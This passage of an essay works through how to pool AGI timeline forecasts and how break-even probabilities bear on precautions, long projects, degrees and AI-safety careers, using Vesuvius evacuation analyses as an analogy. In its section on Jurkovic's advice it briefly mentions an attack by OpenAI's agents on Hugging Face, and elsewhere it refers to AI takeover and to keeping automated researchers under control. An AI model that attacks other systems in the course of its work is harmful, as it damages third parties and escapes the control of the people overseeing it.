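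Ord adds that many forecasters already have broad forecasts. He divides Kokotajlo's curve from early 2026 by American presidential terms, which puts 28% on AGI arriving in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later than that. Ord thinks a politician who understood this would conclude that Kokotajlo has no idea when AGI will arrive, and he considers that a fairly good summary. He suggests that mixing the 2023 curves of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil would be a reasonable approach.

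A broad distribution rules out confidence in any single year, but it doesn't settle whether AGI within ten years is likely. Ord's distribution gives it about a 45% chance, and moving the median a few years earlier would raise that above 50%.

One objection to Ord is that forecasters shouldn't all get equal weight. Some have built explicit models and published their errors, while others have only given a number in an interview. Armstrong and Sotala suggest giving more weight to experts with a good track record, clear predictions that can be proved wrong, and methods that break the problem into testable parts. By that standard, the AI Futures Project deserves more weight than a famous scientist who names a decade.

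These criteria are of limited help, though, because a model can meet them through careful work and still rest on a wrong assumption about how long AGI takes to follow automated coding. Forecasters who were accurate on short-term questions haven't shared any one view of the long term. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Armstrong and Sotala concede that when experts disagree strongly, we usually can't tell who is right.

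Another risk of judging the arguments directly is that people tend to find the arguments for their existing view stronger. Armstrong and Sotala recommend asking whether a prediction would seem as convincing if someone quite different had made it. A reader could, for example, imagine that Naam had written METR's report on Anthropic. Giving one camp more weight makes sense if the reader's reason for doing so would still seem convincing after such a change of author, but that reason will rarely justify giving the camp nearly all the weight.

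### Pooling three forecasts

Suppose three forecasters put the chance of AGI within ten years at 90%, 50% and 20%. Their average is 53%. A common alternative is to take the geometric mean of the odds, which for three forecasters means multiplying the odds and taking the cube root. The odds are 9, 1 and 0.25, their product is 2.25, and the cube root is 1.31, which corresponds to a probability of 57%.

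Here the two methods nearly agree, but they come apart when one forecaster is very confident.

| Forecasts | Average | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 50%, 20% | 53% | 57% |
| 99%, 50%, 20% | 56% | 74% |
| 90%, 50%, 1% | 47% | 31% |

The average fits Ord's idea of a mixture, in which one of the three forecasters has the right picture and you don't know which. Using the geometric mean assumes that confidence is a sign of evidence, so a forecaster who moves from 90% to 99% raises the result by 17 points.

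The geometric mean does have one mathematical advantage. It gives the same result whether you pool the forecasts before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose evidence appears that is twice as likely if AGI is coming within ten years as if it isn't, and everyone doubles their odds. The geometric mean is then 72% in either order. The average is 65% if you update the three forecasts first, but 70% if you average them first and then update. The two averages match only if you also give more weight to the forecaster who most expected the evidence.

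For AGI, the average is still the safer choice. No outcome has yet corrected overconfident AGI forecasters, so the difference between a 90% and a 99% forecast may reflect temperament more than knowledge. The median, 50% in this example, is safer still, because it doesn't depend on how extreme the outer forecasts are. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, although it didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

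Pooling is much less reliable when forecasters share their sources. If two colleagues of the first forecaster read the same report she did and also say 90%, the average of the five forecasts is 68% and the geometric mean 74%, although the colleagues have added no new information. Counting each of the November 2026 revisions separately would be the same mistake.

Independent evidence would justify a stronger conclusion than either method gives. If two people start at 50% and each moves to 70% after seeing independent evidence, someone who has seen both pieces of evidence should say 84%. If the two had read the same report, that person should say 70%. Asking what each forecaster read therefore helps more than choosing a formula for combining their forecasts.

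Combining forecasts of different milestones causes a worse problem, because the result may not be the probability of any event. Averaging LEAP's 15% with Metaculus's 75% gives 45%, but their definitions of AGI differ so much that it is unclear what the 45% refers to. In the example, suppose that the 90% is the chance of automated coding, the 50% is for AGI, and the 20% is for a stricter kind of AGI. If automated coding has a 60% chance of leading to AGI within the ten years, the first forecast becomes 54%. If AGI within ten years would have a 50% chance of meeting the stricter definition, the third becomes 40%. Both methods now give 48%.

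Most of the disagreement was about definitions, and converting the forecasts to a common definition changes the answer from "likely" to "possible". The two conversion rates are guesses, but pooling the original numbers would have tacitly assumed that all three events were the same.

### Changing the weights

Even when all three forecasts are for the same event, the answer depends on whom one trusts.

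| Weight on 90%, 50% and 20% | Average | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| One third each | 53% | 57% |
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 63% | 68% |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 53% | 55% |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | 45% | 46% |
| 10%, 45%, 45% | 41% | 40% |

All these weights are defensible, and they produce averages from 40% to 68%. If the other two forecasters share the remaining weight equally, the average is above 50% whenever the first forecaster gets more than 27% of the weight. A reader who gives her a third of the weight would therefore call AGI within ten years likely, while one who gives her a quarter would call it only possible.

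Some of this will become clearer with time, because forecasters who disagree about the next ten years usually disagree about the next year too. Suppose the three forecasters also gave AGI a 50%, 10% and 2% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and it doesn't. If they started with equal weights, the first forecaster's weight should fall to 21%, while the other two rise to 38% and 41%. The weighted average chance that AGI arrives in the rest of the ten years would then be 41%, down from 53% for the whole period. About half of that drop comes from having one year less for AGI to arrive, and the rest from trusting the first forecaster less.

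## When the difference between likely and possible changes a decision

People who weigh the same forecasts differently can reasonably put the chance of AGI within ten years anywhere from 40% to 68%, and more reading is unlikely to settle the matter before they have to make plans. They may not need to settle it, because most choices that depend on AGI have a break-even probability, the chance of AGI at which both options are equally good. An estimate only has to be accurate enough to tell whether the chance is above or below that number.

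Suppose one person puts the chance of AGI within ten years at 60%, which makes it likely, and another puts it at 25%, which makes it possible. If they want the same things, they should choose differently only when the break-even probability lies between 25% and 60%.

### Paying to avoid a loss

The simplest decision is whether to pay for protection. Suppose preparing costs C whether or not AGI arrives, and averts a loss of L if it does. Someone who doesn't prepare loses P × L on average, where P is the probability that AGI arrives. Preparing is therefore worthwhile when P is greater than C/L.

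If C is 2 and L is 20, the threshold is 10%. Preparing averts an expected loss of 12 for someone who puts the chance of AGI at 60%, and 5 for someone who puts it at 25%. Both losses exceed C, so both people should prepare, as should someone who puts the chance at 12%.

L includes only the loss that preparing would prevent, which may be much less than the total loss from AGI. For example, if AGI has a 50% chance of causing a loss of 80, and preparing would prevent half of that loss, L is 80 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 20.

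The two people may still disagree about how much to prepare. Suppose a second precaution costs another 2 but prevents only 5 more in losses. Its threshold is 40%, so only the person at 60% should pay for it.

Ord expects many government ministers, once they hear how widely forecasts range, to believe whichever date suits them. He compares this mistake to that of a mayor who ignores a 20% chance that the nearby volcano will erupt next year because experts also find it credible that it won't.

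Volcanologists have worked out what such a mayor should do. *Probabilistic criteria for volcano evacuation decisions* (Woo, 2008) develops thresholds for evacuation by weighing its cost against the lives it could save. *Principles of volcanic risk metrics* (Marzocchi and Woo, 2009) applies the C/L rule to Vesuvius, near Naples, and estimates that a three-month evacuation costs about €8,000 per resident. It values a life using a scheme that offered families €30,000, or about €8,600 a person, to move out of the danger zone. A long-term resident has roughly a 1% chance of dying in an eruption, so the authorities were in effect paying about €860,000 per life saved, which the paper rounds down to €800,000.

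If Vesuvius erupted, an evacuation would save the lives of about one resident in ten. L is therefore a tenth of €800,000, or €80,000 per resident, and the threshold is 10%. By this calculation, a 10% chance of an eruption is enough to justify evacuating the city, though a scientist might consider it far too uncertain.

The cost and the probability must cover the same period. Ord's mayor faces a 20% chance over a year. Keeping people away for that long would cost four times as much as a three-month evacuation, which raises the threshold from 10% to 40%. On the Vesuvius figures, then, the mayor shouldn't evacuate for the year. But he should pay for cheaper measures, such as arranging transport and putting emergency services on alert, and evacuate if the three-month risk rises above 10%.

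The same applies to precautions against AGI with a yearly cost. If a precaution costs 1 a year and averts a loss of 20 only in the year AGI arrives, it is worth paying for when the chance of AGI that year is above 5%. Assuming the yearly chance stays constant until AGI arrives, a 60% chance over ten years is 8.8% a year, and a 25% chance is 2.8% a year. The person at 60% should therefore keep paying and the person at 25% should not, although they agreed about the single payment of 2.

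### Tiny probabilities

If the possible loss is large enough, the C/L rule seems to justify acting on almost any probability. When L is a million times C, the threshold is one in a million. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* acknowledges the problem that people can defend every additional safety measure by pointing to a possible catastrophe.

The rule also limits how much it makes sense to spend on reducing a small risk. At €800,000 per life, removing a one-in-a-million chance of death is worth at most 80 cents, and few precautions cost that little.

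Only about one in ten eruptions of Vesuvius would be large enough to endanger an outer zone around the volcano. Even if scientists were certain that Vesuvius was about to erupt, the chance of an eruption that threatened this zone would be about 10%. An evacuation would probably save less than a tenth of the people there, so the chance would have to be above 10% to justify one. Marzocchi and Woo conclude that evacuating the outer zone is never justified on current evidence, although the eruption that would reach it is the worst one they consider.

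The threshold can also be much lower than 10%. At Campi Flegrei, a volcanic area near Naples where nobody knows which vent will open, Marzocchi and Woo divide the map into small squares. If a flow of hot gas and ash reached a square, an evacuation would have saved nearly everyone there, so the threshold for each square is only 1%. *Cost-benefit analysis for evacuation decision-support* (2023) uses the same kind of comparison for areas with scattered vents and expresses it as a "break-even" probability of death.

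The worry about tiny probabilities is harder to answer when someone claims that L is practically infinite, because any finite cost then passes the test. In such cases P is usually a guess, and one could just as easily guess that the precaution makes the disaster more likely. But people can act on a 25% chance of AGI without resolving this, just as they insure their homes against fires that are far less likely.

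### Projects that pay off later

The second kind of decision is whether to start a project whose benefits are years away. The project may be worth much less if AGI arrives before it is finished. If AGI has a probability p of arriving within ten years, and its chance of arriving in each year it hasn't yet arrived is constant, then the probability that it has not arrived after t years is (1 − p)^(t/10).

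Suppose a project takes five years and is worth 1.5 times as much as the best immediate alternative, but is worth nothing if AGI comes first. If the chance of AGI within ten years is 60%, and the risk is the same each year, the project has a 63% chance of finishing in time and is worth 1.5 × 0.63, or 0.95 times the alternative. If the chance of AGI is 25%, the project has an 87% chance of finishing in time and is worth 1.30 times the alternative. So a person who estimates 25% should start the project, and one who estimates 60% shouldn't. The break-even estimate is about 56%.

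Wrongly turning the project down loses more than wrongly starting it. Someone who starts it when the right probability is 60% gives up 5% of the value of the alternative, while someone who turns it down when the right probability is 25% gives up 30%. A person who can't decide between the two views and gives them equal weight should value the project at the average, 1.12 times the value of the alternative, and start it.

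Longer projects have to be much better than the alternative.

| Time until the project pays off | Chance of finishing before AGI, at 60% | At 25% | How many times better than the alternative it must be, at 60% | At 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 63% | 87% | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 10 years | 40% | 75% | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 20 years | 16% | 56% | 6.3 | 1.8 |

Neither person should start a 20-year project that is worth only 1.5 times the alternative, because its expected value is 0.24 at 60% and 0.84 at 25%, both below the alternative's value of 1. If the project is worth three times the alternative, the values rise to 0.48 and 1.69, so only the person at 25% should start it.

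In general, a project worth m times the alternative has a break-even ten-year probability of 1 − m^(−10/t).

| Time until the project pays off | Worth 1.1 times the alternative | 1.5 times | 2 times | 5 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 38% | 87% | 97% | over 99% |
| 5 years | 17% | 56% | 75% | 96% |
| 10 years | 9% | 33% | 50% | 80% |
| 20 years | 5% | 18% | 29% | 55% |

Six of the 16 break-even probabilities fall between 25% and 60%. In the other ten cases, the two people should make the same choice. They are most likely to disagree about quick projects that are slightly better than the alternative and slow ones that are several times better.

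Ord did a similar calculation about writing another book after *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on threats to humanity's survival. He had thought there was no longer time, since a book takes about five years to plan, sell to a publisher, write, publish and have an effect. But he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a new book would keep about 80% of its expected value. It is worth writing if, leaving that risk aside, it would be at least 1.25 times as valuable as his next best option.

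Ord's ten-year probability is roughly 45%. If the chance were the same each year, that would give 26% in the first five years, but his five-year figure is lower because he expects more of the probability to fall later in the decade. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI, because the best option is often several times better than the next one.

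Charities face the same problem when they compare benefits that arrive in different years. *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* criticises how the charity evaluator GiveWell discounted future benefits. GiveWell reduced their value by 4% a year, including 1.4 percentage points for the chance that some major change would make its estimates irrelevant. But a 2022 forecast that gave transformative AI (TAI) a 50% chance by 2040 implied a 3.8% yearly chance of such a change from AI alone. The essay calculates that a total discount rate of 7% would have cut the estimated value of deworming charities by about 45%. It adds that a constant rate is only a rough approximation, and that a better model would track the chance of a major change year by year.

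### When the assumptions change

The five-year example assumes that the hazard is constant, that the project yields nothing until it is finished, and that AGI makes the project worthless. None of these will be exactly true. The table shows how the project's value changes when one assumption changes and the ten-year probability stays the same.

| Assumption | Value at 60% | Value at 25% |
|---|---|---|
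| Original example | 0.95 | 1.30 |
| Three quarters of the ten-year probability falls in the first five years | 0.83 | 1.22 |
| Half of the benefit arrives evenly along the way | 1.08 | 1.35 |
| The project keeps half its value if AGI comes first | 1.22 | 1.40 |
| The project is worth twice as much if AGI comes first | 2.05 | 1.70 |

The hazard may be concentrated in the next few years if, for example, growth in computing power slows after 2030. That would make a five-year project less attractive but could make a 20-year project more attractive. If the yearly hazard falls to 2% after the first ten years, the person at 60% has a 33% chance of finishing a 20-year project before AGI instead of 16%. She would then need the project to be about three times as good as the alternative, rather than six times.

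The benefits a project produces before it is finished make a large difference. For the person at 60%, the original project becomes as good as the alternative if only about a fifth of its benefit arrives evenly over the five years. Many projects meet that standard, since a researcher publishes partial results and someone building an organisation helps people before it reaches full size. Assuming that all of a project's value arrives on the last day therefore makes early AGI look like a stronger reason to give up the project than it is.

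AGI's effect on the payoff can matter more than its arrival date. The original project also breaks even at 60% if it keeps just 9% of its value after AGI. If it keeps all of it, the date makes no difference. If AGI increases the project's value, the person who thinks AGI is likely has the stronger reason to start (last row).

Readers of the GiveWell essay asked which benefits would last. One pointed out that saving a child's life could be worth more if AI later brings longer and better lives, while extra income could be worth less if AI makes the recipients much richer. AI might also take years to affect the poorest countries, so a charity's work there could keep its value for some time after AGI arrives. The essay's author accepted that these points weakened the conclusion.

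A person who expects AGI soon could reasonably save more or less than other people, depending on what she thinks money will buy afterwards. *Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI* suggests that saving could be better than spending if $1,000 today became $1 million in 2040, when there might be far better things to buy. But it also says that nobody knows whether capital will still be worth anything.

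The immediate alternative can also be worth more if AGI is close. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends that people trying to influence how AI develops consider both how probable each arrival date is and how much they could achieve if AGI arrived then. A strategy that would do a lot of good if AGI arrived on a less probable date can therefore be the best choice.

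### Waiting for evidence

Waiting is useful only if new evidence could change the decision. Suppose the person at 60% expects next year's evidence either to raise her estimate for the same ten-year period to 90% or to lower it to 30%, with equal chances. The person at 25% expects a change to either 45% or 5%, also with equal chances.

For the precaution with a 10% threshold, the evidence can't help the person at 60%, because she should prepare whether it moves her to 90% or 30%. It could help the person at 25%, who would save the cost of preparing if it lowered her estimate to 5%. That saving is worth 0.5 on average. But AGI might arrive while she waits, and in this example the expected loss from a year's delay is also about 0.5, so she gains nothing by waiting.

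The person at 25% should start the five-year project whether the evidence points to 45% or 5%, but this time the evidence could help the person at 60%. The project is worth 0.47 if the right figure is 90%, so she should avoid it in that case, and 1.25 if the right figure is 30%. She can begin with the immediate option and switch to the project a year later if the evidence points to 30%. The delay lowers the project's value to 1.21, but her plan is worth about 1.1 on average, compared with 1 if she rules the project out today.

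The difference of about 0.1 is the option value, which is what she gains by being able to change her mind. It is also the most she should give up, on average, to keep the project available. If keeping it available meant accepting an immediate option worth 0.7 instead of 1, her plan would be worth only about 0.96, and she should rule the project out now.

Waiting can also make a decision harder to carry out. Marzocchi and Woo consider whether the authorities around Vesuvius should evacuate or wait when the risk is already above the threshold but the next scientific bulletin might show it falling. If the risk is as likely to rise as to fall, the authorities should evacuate at once when a delay would leave more than an extra 10% of people behind. A delay of a day or two might do that, because the roads around Naples could become gridlocked. Where an evacuation would go smoothly, waiting for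 the next bulletin may be sensible.

A year probably won't bring evidence as decisive as in the example. Ord thinks uncertainty about dates will very likely last until transformative AI is nearly here, when only crude responses will be left. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also rejects waiting for experts to agree, and recommends deciding in advance which events should make planners reconsider, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks on its own, or automating more than half of AI research. It warns against treating such events as automatic triggers, because AI has already passed many milestones that once seemed remarkable without any dramatic change in policy. A person making her own plans should also check that she would still have time to act after the event she has chosen.

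### Planning around the median

A common shortcut is to treat the median date as a deadline and start only projects that would finish before it. If AGI has the same chance of arriving each year until it arrives, the median is about 7.6 years away when the chance of AGI within ten years is 60%, and 24 years away when that chance is 25%.

A project that finishes on the median date keeps half its expected value, so it breaks even if it is worth twice the alternative. Using the median as a deadline works for projects worth about that much and fails for others. Under that rule, the person at 60% would reject a ten-year project worth three times the alternative, even though its expected value is 1.2 times the alternative. The person at 25% would accept a 20-year project worth 1.5 times the alternative, even though its expected value is only 0.84 times the alternative.

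The shortcut is worse for precautions. Someone whose median forecast for AGI is 24 years away might decide not to prepare yet, even though she gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving within ten years and preparing is worthwhile at a 10% chance.

Treating the median forecast as a deadline can lead people to abandon good work. Someone who expects AGI in 2029 might drop a project that would be most useful in 2030 and spend months looking for a faster one, although the original project would have done some good every year. The median is a reasonable deadline only if the forecast puts almost all of its probability close to that date, and few published forecasts do.

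Planning around one detailed scenario is riskier still, because more things have to go as expected. *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, for example, describes a future in which the government brings AI companies under near-total oversight in late 2026 and AI agents do most of the companies' work from 2027. A plan that relied on both could fail even if AGI arrived on the forecast date.

### Ignoring timelines

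Others argue that people spend too much time on forecasts because they already know what to do. Some campaigners for a pause in AI development say a pause would be a good idea whether AGI is two years away or twenty, and that a plan which changes with every new model is probably a bad one. A related argument is that the exact date doesn't matter if AGI will probably arrive within one's lifetime.

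The lifetime argument works for deciding whether AGI deserves any attention. Suppose one person puts the chance of AGI within ten years at 60% and another puts it at 25%. If the chance of it arriving in any given year, provided it hasn't already, stays constant, their chances within 40 years are 97% and 68%. Both should expect AGI during the life of a typical 30-year-old.

It also makes sense to ignore timelines when one option is better at every plausible probability. For anyone whose estimate is somewhere between 25% and 60%, the precaution with a 10% threshold is worth taking, and further work on the forecast would be wasted effort. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives similar examples for governments, such as building technical expertise and the ability to test AI systems. It recommends continuous support for research and training, because these take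 years to produce results and repeatedly stopping and starting is expensive.

The argument fails when people agree on a goal but have to choose how to pursue it. A campaigner who is certain that a pause is right may still have to choose between lobbying for a bill this year and spending five years training organisers. The training might achieve 1.5 times as much as the lobbying, but only if it is finished before AGI arrives. In that case, she should choose the training if the chance of AGI arriving first is 25%, and the bill if it is 60%.

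## Choosing studies and a career

The benefits of a degree come years after it starts, so the break-even probabilities above apply to it, but those benefits depend on what the student wants. A student who wants to influence how AI develops loses much of the value of her training if others make the important decisions before she qualifies. One who wants a secure income loses out only when employers use AI instead of her, which may be years after AI can do the work. The same forecast can therefore be a good reason to skip a degree for a future AI policy adviser but a poor reason for a future accountant.

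### Where a year of work does the most good

In AI safety, "leverage" means how much good a piece of work would do if AGI arrived at a particular time. Greenblatt thinks leverage is highest if AGI comes soon, and that most people in the field should plan for that case. Few people work on the problem today, so each contributes a larger share of the total effort. Fast development is also more dangerous, so there is more risk to reduce. Useful work is easier to identify too, because the companies, methods and politicians that would matter in 2028 are mostly already here.

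His argument also requires early dates to be reasonably probable. In spring 2026 he gave fully automated AI research about an even chance of arriving within five years. He adds that work aimed at early dates usually stays useful if AGI comes later, but that the reverse is less true.

Another argument for his side is about timing. Suppose 500 people work on AI safety, and AGI is equally likely to arrive in exactly ten years or exactly 20. If it hasn't arrived after ten years, all of them will spend the next ten preparing for the later date. So even if everyone works only on the early date until then, each date gets 5,000 years of work. Splitting the group evenly today would give the early date 2,500 and the later one 7,500. The argument doesn't hold for work that people can't postpone, such as building a research field, which takes many years whenever it starts.

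Ord thinks people in AI safety underrate that kind of work. His list includes founding organisations, building movements, foundational research and rising through a government. In 2009 he co-founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate a large part of their income. More than 10,000 people have joined, so he has achieved far more than he could have by donating alone. Ten years ago he didn't know what Allan Dafoe meant by "AI governance", a field that now has hundreds of practitioners. These examples show how much such work can achieve, but not how much it usually does, because Ord picked them after they had succeeded and many new organisations and fields achieve little.

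Ord and Greenblatt disagree partly about what other people are already working on. Ord agrees that governments and academics should prepare more for early AGI, but suspects that AI safety professionals already focus on it too much. If so, the next person to join the field would add more by starting a project that takes a long time to produce results. Ord admits he doesn't know how the field divides its effort.

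Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor made the most explicit attempt to compare leverage across dates, published by Forethought. They consider AI research becoming fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They argue that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the world that survives is a good one. To estimate how good it would be, each multiplied four probabilities: that the world avoids rule by a handful of people, that it avoids other catastrophes, that enough people with good values hold power, and that those people don't make serious mistakes in working out what they want and weighing trade-offs.

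Taylor's figures multiply to 0.21 for 2027 (0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50) and 0.27 for 2035, which is 29% higher. MacAskill's results are much lower, at 0.044 for 2027 and 0.068 for 2035, but the increase is larger, at 54%. So if a researcher could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in a world where automation comes in 2035, she would need to cut it by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world for the earlier date to offer more leverage.

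MacAskill and Taylor think experienced people who can start immediately probably meet that standard, but funders probably don't, because it takes time to spend large sums well. For work on improving the future if humans stay in control, they tentatively favour planning for 2045. Their estimates are too uncertain to rely on heavily. One puts the chance that people with good enough values hold power in the 2027 case at 57%, the other at 16%, and they say that estimates made on another day could have favoured the early date.

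The advice that depends least on such guesses is to plan for different arrival dates depending on one's position. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, suggests that people at leading AI companies and in key government jobs should focus on preparing for AGI that arrives very early, and high-school students for AGI that arrives later, even if they all have the same forecast. A 17-year-old can do little about a system that arrives next year, however likely it is.

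### A master's degree and a doctorate

The blog Multiplier gives the example of a student who starts a two-year master's in public policy in January 2027. She contributes nothing while she studies, is 40% more effective from 2029 to 2036 than she would have been without the degree, and gets no benefit from it after that. If she treats the end of 2033 as a deadline, the degree doesn't change her total contribution, because five years of work at 1.4 times her ordinary effectiveness equals seven ordinary years.

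Multiplier then replaces the deadline with a rough estimate, endorsed by Greenblatt, of when people will make the decisions that matter most for AI. The estimate places 15% of those decisions' importance before 2029, 25% in 2029 to 2032, 20% in 2033 to 2036, and the rest later. Without the degree, the student is working during all three periods up to 2036, for a score of 60. With it, she misses the first 15%, but her work counts 1.4 times as much during the next 45%, for a score of 63, so the degree comes out slightly ahead.

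Accounting for leverage reverses the result. If work before 2029 counts three times as much as later work, the first period is worth 45 points instead of 15, and starting work immediately beats the degree by 90 to 63. Starting immediately wins whenever early work counts more than 1.2 times as much. Multiplier takes its factor of three from a 2024 survey that asked a slightly different question, and acknowledges that the factor could be quite wrong. Its author is on a four-year leave of absence from a master's degree and probably won't go back, but doesn't claim that nobody should do a master's.

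The result also depends on the assumption that students do no useful work. If the student did half as much useful work while studying as she would in a job, the degree would be the better choice unless early work counted more than 2.4 times as much as later work.

That correction matters more for a doctorate, which takes longer but consists largely of research. In January 2023, an adviser at 80,000 Hours, giving a personal view, used Metaculus's forecasts at the time to calculate how much a six-year delay would reduce the value of a career. Forecasters gave a 41% chance that AGI would arrive after January 2029 and a 9% chance that it already existed. Excluding the 9%, a career starting six years later would keep 41/91, or 45%, of its value, so the doctorate would have to make someone slightly more than twice as effective to make up for the delay.

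The adviser thought this calculation made doctorates look worse than they are. Doctoral students are more like junior researchers than pupils, and some have produced well-known AI safety research before graduating. People who skip the doctorate spend their first years learning too, and some careers are closed to them.

The next table shows how much more effective a five-year doctorate must make someone over the following 30 years for them to achieve as much as they would by starting work now. It assumes that the chance of AGI arriving in a given year, if it hasn't already, stays constant, and it counts only work done before AGI.

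| Useful work during the doctorate, compared with a job | AGI within ten years at 60% | At 25% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% more effective | 27% |
| Half as much | 31% | 13% |
| Three quarters as much | 16% | 7% |

If a student does half as much useful work as they would in a job, instead of none, the required gain halves. Lowering the chance of AGI from 60% to 25% has about the same effect. A good supervisor and a relevant topic can therefore matter as much as whether AGI is likely or only possible, which supports the adviser's view that personal fit should usually decide the question. But leverage also matters. If work in the first five years counts three times as much, the figures in the middle row rise to 93% and 40%.

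One reader objected that forecasts of earlier AGI should still reduce the number of people who start doctorates. That is compatible with the adviser's advice, because the sooner AGI is expected, the better the fit a doctorate has to be. The adviser also gave three reasons against some doctorates: American ones often begin with a year or two of classes, university researchers find it harder to work on the most advanced models, and many students find doctorates emotionally gruelling. Anyone who hasn't checked whether they could get the job they want without a doctorate should apply for that job first.

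### Advice for a date that keeps moving

Nikola Jurkovic, who has led workshops on planning for early AGI, wrote in late 2024 that he expected AGI in three years. He defined AGI as AI that could do 95% of the remote work that existed in 2022, and his median forecast was the end of 2027. By February 2026 he had moved the median to the end of 2029. In November 2026, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic, he moved it back to around the end of 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown.

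The table shows what each date implies for someone considering one or two years of training that produces nothing until it ends. It assumes that the chance of AGI arriving in any given year, if it hasn't arrived already, stays the same, and it ignores retirement.

| Date of forecast | Median for AGI | Years left | Gain needed from one year of training | From two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | end of 2027 | 3 | 26% | 59% |
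| February 2026 | end of 2029 | 3.9 | 20% | 43% |
| November 2026 | end of 2027 | 1.1 | 85% | 240% |

Some of Jurkovic's original advice holds for all three dates. He told readers to try for what they want directly before spending time preparing for it, for example by applying to an AI company before spending a year at an unrelated one to build credentials. An application takes days, and someone who is rejected can still follow the original plan. He advised researchers outside the companies to multiply the importance of their work by the chance that a company would use it, which makes sense regardless of when AGI arrives. He also recommended looking after one's health, and sustainable habits are much the same for three years as for ten.

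His rule that only work finished before AGI matters is harder to apply when his forecast changes. Someone who turned down a two-year master's in January 2025 because AGI was three years away would have finished it by the end of 2026, a year before even his present median. Someone who started a three-year project in February 2026 would have expected to finish comfortably before his median, but will now finish more than a year after it. Either choice could have been reasonable given the odds, but a plan that works for only one of his dates can fail when he revises his forecast.

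Other parts of the advice depended on his forecast of close government control by late 2026, which he thought would leave outside researchers with little influence. So he suggested avoiding drugs, debt and dubious company to stay eligible for a security clearance. Most people would give up little by following this suggestion, but outsiders have had more influence in 2026 than he expected, and METR's report even changed his own forecast.

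*Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) gives much narrower advice. Jurkovic thinks the median for superintelligence may be early 2028 if nobody slows development, and that avoiding catastrophe could require a pause, or a much slower pace, within six to twelve months. He wants people without technical skills to persuade AI companies to slow down without waiting for governments, or to lobby California's state government. If there is an incident about ten times as serious as July's attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face, he would add lobbying in Washington. He wants technical people outside the companies to measure AI progress and investigate incidents, to make a pause practical and the case for it clear. He thinks some should still work on keeping early automated researchers under control.

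Jurkovic thinks most non-technical people in AI safety are working on plans that won't produce results in time. That follows from his forecast, but in less than two years he moved his median two years later and then two years earlier. If his campaign succeeds, slower projects will regain their value. Someone who can take leave or defer a place at university could work on such a campaign for a year without giving up much if it turns out to be unnecessary, but anyone who would have to close an organisation that took years to build should want stronger evidence.

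### What young workers' jobs show about AGI

People who mainly want a secure income can look at how young workers have fared so far. In August 2025 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that US employment among 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to other workers. In an August 2026 update they found no widespread displacement, but estimated that young people's employment in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers.

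A relative gap doesn't show how many jobs disappeared. If employment in the exposed jobs had stayed the same while employment among the peers grew by 23%, the gap would also be 19%. Companies may also hire fewer beginners because of factors like high interest rates or earlier over-hiring, which could affect software firms more than, say, care homes.

Even if AI caused the whole gap, the data couldn't show whether AGI within ten years is likely or only possible. Companies can replace some junior staff with AI that falls far short of AGI, because routine tasks are easier to automate than the unwritten knowledge of experienced workers. Slow adoption could also leave employment almost unchanged a year before AGI. The data are more useful to a student deciding whether to leave university for a junior desk job, since she would be joining the group that seems to be doing worst.

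### From a capable system to a lost job

The delay between AI being able to do a job and employers using it for that job matters a great deal when choosing a career. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, a blog post from before the November 2026 revisions, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 50% chance by 2034. It then gives a 25% chance that AI will be doing half of all knowledge work less than three years after that, and a 50% chance that this will take less than ten. Personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them, and AI has so far spread faster.

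If the delay follows a lognormal curve through those two points, we can combine it with the two forecasts used above.

| AI does half of all knowledge work | AGI within ten years at 60% | At 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 21% | 8% |
| Within 20 years | 44% | 21% |

Someone who thinks AGI within ten years is likely can therefore still doubt that AI will be doing most office work by then. If companies adopted AGI as soon as it existed, the figures in the top row would be 60% and 25%. The table is not a forecast for any one job, since translators or junior programmers could lose work long before AI does half of all work, and pay in an occupation can fall while most people in it still have jobs.

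### Leaving education or finishing

A student who leaves university early starts earning sooner but earns less later. The table shows how much a degree must raise her pay to make up for the wages she loses while finishing it. The figures are based on a 40-year career after graduation and exclude tuition fees. In the middle two columns, the extra pay ends when AGI arrives. In the last two, it lasts another five years because employers take time to adopt AI.

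| Years of study left | Ends at AGI, 60% | Ends at AGI, 25% | Ends five years later, 60% | Ends five years later, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 4% | 7% | 4% |
| 3 | 37% | 14% | 24% | 12% |
| 4 | 54% | 19% | 34% | 16% |

Whether AGI is likely or only possible, a student with one year left should usually find it worthwhile to finish, because the degree needs to raise her pay by only 4% to 10% to justify that year. The forecast matters more to a student who has yet to start. If she expects a degree to raise her pay by 30%, a four-year course is worth starting at a 25% chance of AGI but not at 60%, even allowing for slow adoption. A course that is cheaper or shorter, or that pays a wage, could be worth starting even at 60%.

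The comparison holds only if she can find a job without the degree at the pay she expects. People who leave university to work on AI safety usually have a specific job in mind, so other students can learn little about their own prospects from them. If the university offers a leave of absence, taking one is safer than dropping out, because the student can go back if the job disappoints or AGI seems further away.

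### Retraining and work that is slow to automate

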